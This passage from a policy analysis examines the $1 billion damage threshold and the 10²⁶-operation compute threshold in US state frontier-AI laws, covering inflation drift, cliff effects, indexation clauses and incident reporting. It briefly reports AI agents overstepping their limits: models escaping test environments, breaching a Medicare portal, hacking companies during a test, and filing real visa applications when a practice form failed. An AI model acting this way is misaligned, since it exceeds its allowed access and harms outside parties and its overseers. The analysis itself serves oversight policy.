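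Legislators may not have wanted the figures to match. They could reasonably treat injury to 51 people as worse than a far larger financial loss, since insurance can pay to replace a building. The value of a statistical life applies to small risks spread over many people, not to the death of a particular person. But the ratio between the two figures will change every year, whatever legislators intended.

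### Whether the change is a defect

One argument for raising the figure as the economy grows is that a richer society can bear a larger loss. FEMA's threshold follows this reasoning, because it is meant to identify disasters that a state cannot handle alone. GAO thought that even personal income was a poor measure of a state's ability to handle them, partly because it omits profits that companies retain, which a state could tax. GAO preferred a broader measure of taxable resources.

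It is less clear that the AI statutes have the same purpose. The American economy produces $1 billion of output in less than 20 minutes, so a loss of that size does not threaten the country's ability to recover, and it still won't in 2040. If such a loss is a grave harm, it must be because of its effect on the people who suffer it.

For them, it matters what kind of growth has occurred. Suppose the economy doubles and the same attack now costs $1.8 billion instead of $900 million, at unchanged prices. The total could have doubled in two ways:

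- The attack hits the same 1,500 businesses, each of which is twice as rich and loses $1.2 million instead of $600,000. Each loses the same share of its wealth as before, so the attack is about as grave as it was, and the fixed threshold covers it only because the victims have more to lose.
- The attack hits 3,000 businesses, each the same size as before and each losing $600,000. Twice as many victims suffer the same loss, so the attack really is worse, and a threshold that now includes it is working properly.

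Actual growth combines the two cases. In rich countries, most of it has come from higher output per person, which is closer to the first. A fixed threshold therefore probably comes to cover harms that are less severe for their victims, but more slowly than its falling share of GDP suggests. Raising the threshold in line with GDP would overcorrect, because it would also exclude attacks that had become worse by reaching more people.

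How much the drift matters depends on what the statute uses the figure for. Under the state laws, the drift adds some reporting, and a society with more valuable systems has good reason to want more information about attacks on them. The drift is harder to defend where the figure limits an official's power to stop a model, because economic growth would widen that power without a vote. California may soon have to consider this problem. The state's latest recommendations, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the Legislature tied that authority to the existing definition of catastrophic risk, it would cover smaller attacks, relative to the economy, every year.

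The drift is worst for a liability shield like the one in Illinois's failed SB 3444, because other people's growing wealth would not compensate victims who could no longer sue.

### The computing threshold drifts the other way

Economic growth brings more harms within the statutes, but better training methods can take models out of them by reducing training below the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model. When California passed its Act, lawyers expected this threshold to cover more developers over time. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that advances in computing and continued investment would push more models above it.

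Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on December 4, 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than the threshold of 10²⁶ (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The officer added that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN (2026)), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the operation count includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's basic training. This matters because California's Act also counts later fine-tuning toward the threshold.

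The word "most" allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must have a safety framework. But the Act would still not require a transparency report for a new model below the threshold, and an unsupervised $5 billion attack by that model would not count as a catastrophic risk, because the definition covers only frontier models. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the Act.

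The speed of this drift depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁶ in about 19 months.

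Progress may have sped up since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) compares 13 OpenAI models by how badly each predicts unseen text from the company's own code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain some of this speedup, so it is only indirect evidence about methods.

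California's legislators foresaw part of the problem. The copy of the Act in AGORA contains a finding that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. The Department of Technology's yearly review is the obvious place to raise this, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date for it.

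According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the reviewers must also consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it. The 10²⁶ threshold makes this difficult. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high, so outsiders may have believed that the Act covered models it did not.

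A lower threshold would cover many of these models again. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticized a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations on November 30, saying that it would burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below the leading models (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens the second point, because most of its 2026 models used less than ten times that much computation and may even fall below the threshold. The burden on smaller developers is a more serious objection, and the gain in coverage would be fairly brief. If the computation needed for a given level of performance still halves every eight months, better methods will cancel a tenfold cut in the threshold in a little over two years.

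## Drafting alternatives and their costs

A legislature can keep inflation from eroding the $1 billion threshold by adding a few sentences that tie the figure to an index. The cliff effect and the framing incentive are harder to fix, because they exist whenever the law sets a threshold and the developer usually makes the first estimate of whether a harm meets it.

### Four ways to keep the dollar figure current

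California already indexes dollar amounts in its privacy law, which covers businesses above a certain yearly revenue. *California § 1798.199.95*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state's privacy agency to adjust the amounts on January 1 of every odd-numbered year for the rise in California consumer prices over the previous two years, measured from August to August. The agency rounds to the nearest dollar, posts the results by January 15 and does not have to go through ordinary rulemaking. It has almost no discretion, so there is little point in lobbying it for a different number.

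The first adjustment, in January 2025, raised the revenue figure from $25 million to $26.625 million and one maximum fine from $2,500 to $2,663, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024). Both rose by 6.5%. But the $25 million figure dated from 2018, and national consumer prices had risen by about 25% since then, so a full correction would have brought it to roughly $31 million. Because the clause covers only the previous two years of inflation, the earlier erosion became permanent. An indexation clause needs a base date to avoid this.

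Merger law indexes its filing thresholds to national output instead of consumer prices. The Federal Trade Commission publishes new figures each January in a notice such as *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). In 2026 the main threshold rose 5.93%, from $126.4 million to $133.9 million (Morrison Foerster, *FTC announces updated HSR filing thresholds for 2026*, 2026). The threshold was $50 million in 2003, the base year for the adjustments. Indexing it to consumer prices would have raised it to only about $88 million.

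The European Union's Solidarity Fund, which helps countries after natural disasters, classes a disaster as major if direct damage exceeds 0.6% of the country's gross national income or €3 billion in 2011 prices, whichever is lower, according to the European Commission's *EU Solidarity Fund* (2024). The €3 billion figure therefore sets the threshold only in the largest economies. Income figures arrive late, so the 2024 thresholds were mostly based on 2022 data.

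For an AI statute, the percentage would have to be tiny, since $1 billion is about 0.003% of American output. If each state used its own output, the same attack could count as catastrophic in Illinois but not in California, whose economy is more than three times as large.

Agency review is the most flexible way to update a threshold, but the least reliable. An agency could consider the cost of restoring data, which no general price index measures. It could also leave the threshold unchanged, as the Treasury did for half a century with its $10,000 threshold for currency reports.

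| Method | $1 billion after 10 years, with 3% inflation and about 2% real growth | Same, with 2.5% inflation and 10% real growth |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Consumer prices | $1.34 billion | $1.28 billion |
| National output, or a fixed share of it | $1.63 billion | $3.32 billion |
| Agency review | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency |

Consumer prices are probably the best default for indexing the thresholds in the state laws. An output index would overcorrect. In a period of very fast growth, it would more than triple a threshold within a decade, just when the legislature might most want reports.

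### A sample clause

The following clause adapts the privacy law's method to California's AI Act.

1. The amount of property damage in the definition of "catastrophic risk" is $1,000,000,000 at September 2025 prices.
2. On January 1, 2027, and on January 1 of each later odd-numbered year, the Department of Technology shall set a new amount. It shall multiply $1,000,000,000 by the Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (U.S. city average, all items, not seasonally adjusted) for the preceding October, and divide the result by the index for September 2025.
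3. The Department shall round the new amount to the nearest $10,000,000 and post it by the preceding December 15.
4. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no index for October, the Department shall use the latest earlier month.
5. The amount in force when an incident begins applies to that incident. A forecast shall use the amount in force, and the prices, on the date of the assessment.

The index was 324.8 in September 2025 and 337.5 in October 2026, so the first adjustment would be

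$1,000,000,000 × 337.5 / 324.8 ≈ $1,039,100,000,

which rounds to $1.04 billion. The attack that cost $990 million in September 2025 would cost about $1.03 billion now, and it would stay below the line.

The Department always starts from the original $1 billion, so rounding errors cannot build up. Rounding to the nearest $100 million would have left the figure unchanged this time. The fourth sentence is needed because the Bureau can miss a month. It published no index for October 2025 because a government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices. The fifth sentence means a developer does not have to guess at inflation when it forecasts an attack several years away.

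If inflation is 3%, a two-year interval lets the figure lose up to about 6% of its value between adjustments, but companies have to change their procedures less often. The clause doesn't change the cliff or the framing incentive. An attack that costs $1.05 billion still triggers every duty, while one that costs $1.03 billion triggers none.

### Duties that increase in steps

With a single threshold, all the extra duties *d* begin at once. A legislature could instead divide them among several thresholds, so that crossing each one adds only part of the burden:

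*d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ.

There are then *n* jumps, each smaller than *d*. Suppose the full set of duties costs a developer $10 million in staff time and unwelcome scrutiny, and a legislature spreads those duties over four thresholds.

| Damage above | Added duty | Assumed cost to the developer | Chance of proof that removes the gain from a false estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | A paragraph in the next quarterly summary | $0.5 million | 7% |
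| $100 million | A report within 15 days | $2 million | 29% |
| $1 billion | Assessment and mitigation in the published framework | $3.5 million | 50% |
| $10 billion | An outside investigation | $4 million | 57% |

The last column divides each cost by $7 million, the maximum combined penalty in California, New York and Illinois for one repeated false statement. With a single threshold, a developer that falsely lowered an estimate from $1.01 billion to $990 million would save the full $10 million, which is more than the penalties even if the false statement were certain to be proved. With four thresholds, it would save $3.5 million. Multiple thresholds therefore weaken the framing incentive as well as the cliff effect, because a smaller saving may not justify the risk of giving a false estimate.

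With four thresholds instead of one, the developer has three more points at which it can gain by shading an estimate, and its staff have to classify many harms that they could previously ignore. Inflation also lowers the real value of each threshold unless the legislature indexes it. But when inflation pushes an attack over one threshold, the developer takes on one more duty instead of the full set.

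A legislature can avoid a jump in penalties by scaling them with the damage. A maximum penalty of 0.1% of the damage would be $990,000 for an attack that causes $990 million in losses and $1.01 million for one that causes $1.01 billion, both close to California's present cap of $1 million. A reporting requirement is harder to scale, though the legislature can vary how soon the report is due.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice varies the deadline by the kind of harm. The Code is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act.

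| Serious incident under the code | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company that puts an incident in the wrong row loses or gains a few days, a much smaller cliff than the one between a report and no report. But the code still covers only "serious" incidents, and it is unclear where that category begins. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the Act's definition arguably does not cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, which killed nobody and did no serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance does count cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. OpenAI reported the hack to the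 EU's AI Office anyway, and the office judged the report insufficient.

### Several measures and graded scales

A statute can also rely less on one number by using several. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer failures and attacks. Gomez and colleagues list its main thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a financial impact above €100,000. Under the detailed rules, an incident that affects a critical service is generally major if it meets at least two of the criteria.

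Suppose an AI statute required a report when an attack met any two of four thresholds: 1,000 businesses affected, 24 hours of disruption, victims in two states, and $100 million of damage. The first wave of deletions at the hosting company would hit 1,500 businesses, almost certainly in several states, so it would be reportable whether or not lost sales counted as property damage. If an attack met all four thresholds, a developer would have to dispute three of them to avoid reporting, whereas under the present definition it needs to dispute only one element. The number of victims and their locations are also easier to check than a sum of losses.

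The test in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) still gives a yes-or-no result, so the cliff remains. The larger problem is that an AI developer may not know how many customers a hacked company has, at least in the first days, whereas a bank knows how many of its own clients have lost service. DORA's monetary thresholds are also fixed in euros, so inflation will erode them.

A graded severity scale sorts harms into several levels instead of dividing them at a single threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a five-level scale to ask 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk.

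| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

On this scale, an incident with 51 casualties is only "substantial", while one with just over $1 billion of damage is "severe". The two halves of the statutory threshold therefore fall at different levels, and neither is near "catastrophic". The scale is also flawed, because its bands, as the paper summarizes them, don't cover a loss of $50 billion. The researchers warn that harms at the same level may not be equally bad, and that small changes to the definitions could change some of their results.

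A legislature would therefore have to agree on five definitions instead of one, and the levels would reduce the cliff effect only if the duties differed between them. The study's most useful feature may be that the experts spread their probabilities for each risk over all five levels rather than choosing one. Developers could do the same in their risk summaries.

### Reports that need no proven harm

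The draft FRONTIER Act requires reports of unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model, even when no harm has followed. The $1 billion threshold does not apply to these events, so there is no cliff effect and inflation does not change which of them must be reported.

Public health has long worked this way. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues suggest that such a rule is justified for AI when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. Stolen model weights fit these conditions well. The developer knows about the theft but may never learn what the thief did with the weights, so a law that applies only after an injury depends on information the developer may never have.

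Loss of control is a less clear-cut category, and the U.S. House of Representatives text does not define it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October. Its model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Nobody processed them, and the department said its systems were never compromised. One lawyer could call this a loss of control and another a clumsy attempt to finish the assigned task. With this kind of trigger, the incentive is to frame the meaning of "control" favorably, rather than the size of the harm.

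A statute can leave less room for argument by naming observable acts, such as a model entering an outside computer system without permission or leaving a test environment.

Near-miss reporting also covers events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes such events in its definition of an incident. The GovAI policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Zaheed Kara, September 2026) recommends making these reports mandatory, including for incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends specifying what data developers must preserve and requiring independent investigations of the worst cases.

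If an attack must be reported whether the damage is above or below $1 billion, the developer gains nothing from skewing the figure. It may still argue that an event was not a near miss. GovAI therefore suggests pilot schemes with a safe harbor, some protection for companies that report early and candidly. International aviation rules similarly require investigations that do not assign blame. The protection should apply to the report, not to liability for the harm. If reporting an attack shielded a developer from lawsuits over it, the developer would have an incentive to describe ordinary failures as whatever the safe harbor covered, much as it would have had under Illinois's SB 3444.

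These rules would bring in more reports, but probably not too many to handle. The Governor of California refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models left test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, far fewer than the currency reports that American banks file. The federal government also seems to be moving away from requiring proof of harm. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it has put a defense official in charge of designing the process.

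Without a clear duty, companies have decided for themselves when to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general inquiries inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

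### Counting linked incidents together

The words "single incident" give developers a reason to divide one harm into several. DORA addresses this by requiring financial firms to add together incidents with the same root cause. Its detailed rules treat repeated smaller incidents as one if they share an apparent cause, occur at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria for a major incident.

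The two waves at the hosting company, three weeks apart and with the same cause, would then count as one attack with $1.5 billion in repair costs, however the developer described them. SB 1047 took a narrower version of this approach by counting damage from a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a common cause. Gomez and colleagues distinguish a shared technical fault, a shared capability of the model and a shared context, each with its own time limit. A shared fault is fairly concrete, but a shared capability could cover almost anything. Anterola and colleagues estimate that phishing with a publicly available frontier model adds $19.2 billion of harm a year, so a rule that added up all of it would pass $1 billion every 19 days. That may describe the harm fairly, but the state would learn little from an urgent report every 19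 days.

Gomez and colleagues propose that officials watch for unusual changes in harms that never stop, as banks do with fraud losses. If phishing losses normally run at about $53 million a day, the trigger might be a month at twice that rate. This requires an agreed baseline, and a developer would have reason to argue for a high one.

Some laws directly forbid splitting. Merger law looks at the buyer's aggregate holdings, so a company that buys $100 million of a rival's shares and later buys another $60 million must count $160 million. Federal law makes it a crime to break up a cash deposit to avoid a currency report. The EU's 2014 procurement directive bans dividing a contract in a way that escapes the rules, unless objective reasons justify it. It also bans choosing a valuation method with the intention of escaping the rules. Almost the same wording would work in an AI statute, where it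 would cover a company that adopts whichever reading of "property damage" keeps it below the threshold.

Intent is hard to prove, though. The Czech officials whose estimates bunched below the thresholds worked mostly under an earlier directive with a similar ban on splitting. Such a ban probably does little unless somebody also checks the estimates.

### Checking the estimate

The least burdensome check is to require the developer to show its calculations. The White House already asks agencies to do this for large federal rules. Its Circular A-4 (2003) calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's yearly effects exceed $1 billion, so that officials see a range and not only one number.

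An AI statute could require each risk summary to state the scenario, the losses that the developer counted, how it grouped events and a range of outcomes. For an attack with a median loss of $500 million and the wide spread used earlier (σ = 1), the developer would report something like this:

| Damage if the attack happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | 5% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 70% |
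| $1 billion to $10 billion | 24% |
| More than $10 billion | 0.1% |

A reader can see that the risk is not safely below $1 billion. The statement would also have to give the result under other reasonable assumptions. The developer in the hosting example could still argue for $900 million, but would have to disclose that the harm exceeds the figure under four of the six combinations of assumptions.

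Requiring companies to disclose the range of estimated harm keeps the cliff and makes it harder for them to avoid the threshold by choosing an estimate just below it. But a public account of the worst plausible attack might help an attacker, so the detailed version should probably go to the state in confidence. Lawyers may also advise a company not to write down high estimates that victims could later use in court. Finally, giving percentages overstates what anyone knows, particularly about biological weapons, where even the shape of the distribution is a guess.

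Outside assessors can test whether the range was stated honestly. The U.S. House bill would require licensed verifiers to report on the very largest developers at least every six months. Each report would have to describe the verifier's methods and any limits on its access. The verifier would send it to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not press for changes to the final text before the government saw it. These reports would be more demanding than the Illinois audits, which mainly check compliance with a framework the developer wrote.

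California has passed two laws on outside assessment since its AI Act, but neither requires developers to hire an assessor. SB 813 creates state-approved verifiers whose use is voluntary, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The report the Governor released in November recommends making independent testing and verification mandatory.

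Even a competent assessor can only narrow the range of a damage forecast, because there are no repair bills to inspect before the damage happens. Two good assessors' estimates might differ by a factor of three.

Independent experts are also scarce in such a small field. One person credited in a November 2026 report on California's law has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the state's emergency office.

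### What agencies can do under the present law

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) to guide officials who implement California's Act and similar laws. The report describes the Act as a way to generate evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the results, while public bodies verify the companies' statements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group Governor Newsom convened, outlined this approach first.

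Singer and colleagues argue that early choices about how detailed companies' frameworks should be, and how officials sort incident information, will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also say the state must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several steps toward this seem possible without a new statute.

The Office of Emergency Services, which runs the channel for incident reports, could invite voluntary reports of events below the $1 billion damage threshold, with space for a range of losses and the assumptions behind it. It could also sort all reports by type of event before anyone has determined the amount of damage. The Attorney General could publish an opinion on whether lost sales count as property damage and when two attacks count as one incident. The Department of Technology could also comment on the $1 billion threshold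 in its yearly review of the coverage thresholds.

Published guidance would not bind developers very tightly, because California agencies generally cannot enforce a general rule that they have not adopted through formal rulemaking, and courts could reject the Attorney General's reading. But the guidance would make it harder for a company to say later that it had chosen a convenient interpretation in good faith.

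The emergency office has express power to designate, by regulation, a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, according to Counsel Stack. A developer may then comply with California's rules by meeting the federal ones. If the White House process became a formal standard that covered intrusions with no proven damage, designating it could widen reporting. But the federal standard need not require reports to California, so the state might learn less than it does now.

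New York's office can go further and consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. California would need a new bill, which Moses notes would ordinarily take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators voted to speed it up.

### How the alternatives compare

| Alternative | Cliff effect | Framing incentive | Erosion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index to consumer prices | No change | No change | Removes the part due to inflation | Figures differ between states unless all adopt it |
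| Index to output, or share of income | No change | No change | Removes nearly all of it | May exclude attacks that really are worse |
| Agency review | No change | No change | Reduces it if the agency acts | Discretion and delay |
| Duties in steps | Several smaller cliffs | Weaker at each line | Smaller effect each time | More lines to apply and index |
| Several measures | Little change | Weaker | Less reliance on dollars | Developers may lack the data |
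| Graded severity scale | Smaller only if duties differ by level | Little change | No change | Disputes over each level |
| Triggers without proven harm | Removed for the listed events | Moves to the definition of the event | Removed for the listed events | More reports |
| Near-miss reports | Smaller | Weaker on amounts | Smaller | A vague category |
| Adding linked incidents together | No change | Much weaker for splitting | No change | Defining a common cause |
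| Ban on splitting | No change | Weaker if somebody checks | No change | Intention is hard to prove |
| Disclosure of range and assumptions | No change | Weaker | No change | Sensitive details, false precision |
| Outside assessment | No change | Weaker | No change | Fees, and few independent experts |

No alternative in the table solves all three problems. Triggers that require no proof of harm come closest, but they work only for events that a legislature can name in advance. The other option without a fixed threshold, an expected-harm standard, depends on probabilities that nobody can yet estimate well enough for enforcement.

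### The case for keeping the plain figure

Four texts now use the same two numbers, so a developer can assess a risk once for California, New York and Illinois. When a court in one state interprets the definition, the other states can learn from its interpretation. If California alone adopted the sample clause, an attack that cost $1.02 billion would be reportable in New York and Illinois but not in California. A national company would still have to follow the lower threshold, so the change would complicate its procedures without reducing its duties.

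The plain figure is also easy to apply when a harm is far above or below it. After the hack of Hugging Face, a California official could say within weeks that the damage fell below the threshold. Europe's law has no such number, and Fischer and Presta write that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the same hack there. During an emergency, a company's engineers would be worse off with a rule that has four damage levels, a two-out-of-four test and a six-month window for related events than with a single sum.

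SB 53's narrow scope was also deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "narrower than its predecessor", the vetoed SB 1047, and described its approach as light-touch. If legislators had insisted on wider triggers in 2025, they might have ended up with no law and no reports. A high threshold also keeps a small state office from having to read thousands of minor notices. The currency reports show this risk, since law enforcement agencies never looked at most of them.

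This is a good case against adjusting the figure in one state at a time and a fairly good one against elaborate scales, but it is weaker against the alternatives that leave the figure alone. A developer could disclose its range and still compare it with $1 billion, and a duty to report stolen weights requires no calculation of damage. The FRONTIER Act keeps both numbers and drops the need for proven harm from two of the four kinds of incident, so its drafters evidently saw no conflict. The 2025 law's narrowness also reflected a judgment about what could pass that year, before any agent had broken into another company's systems. Newsom's own administration now recommends wider incident reporting.
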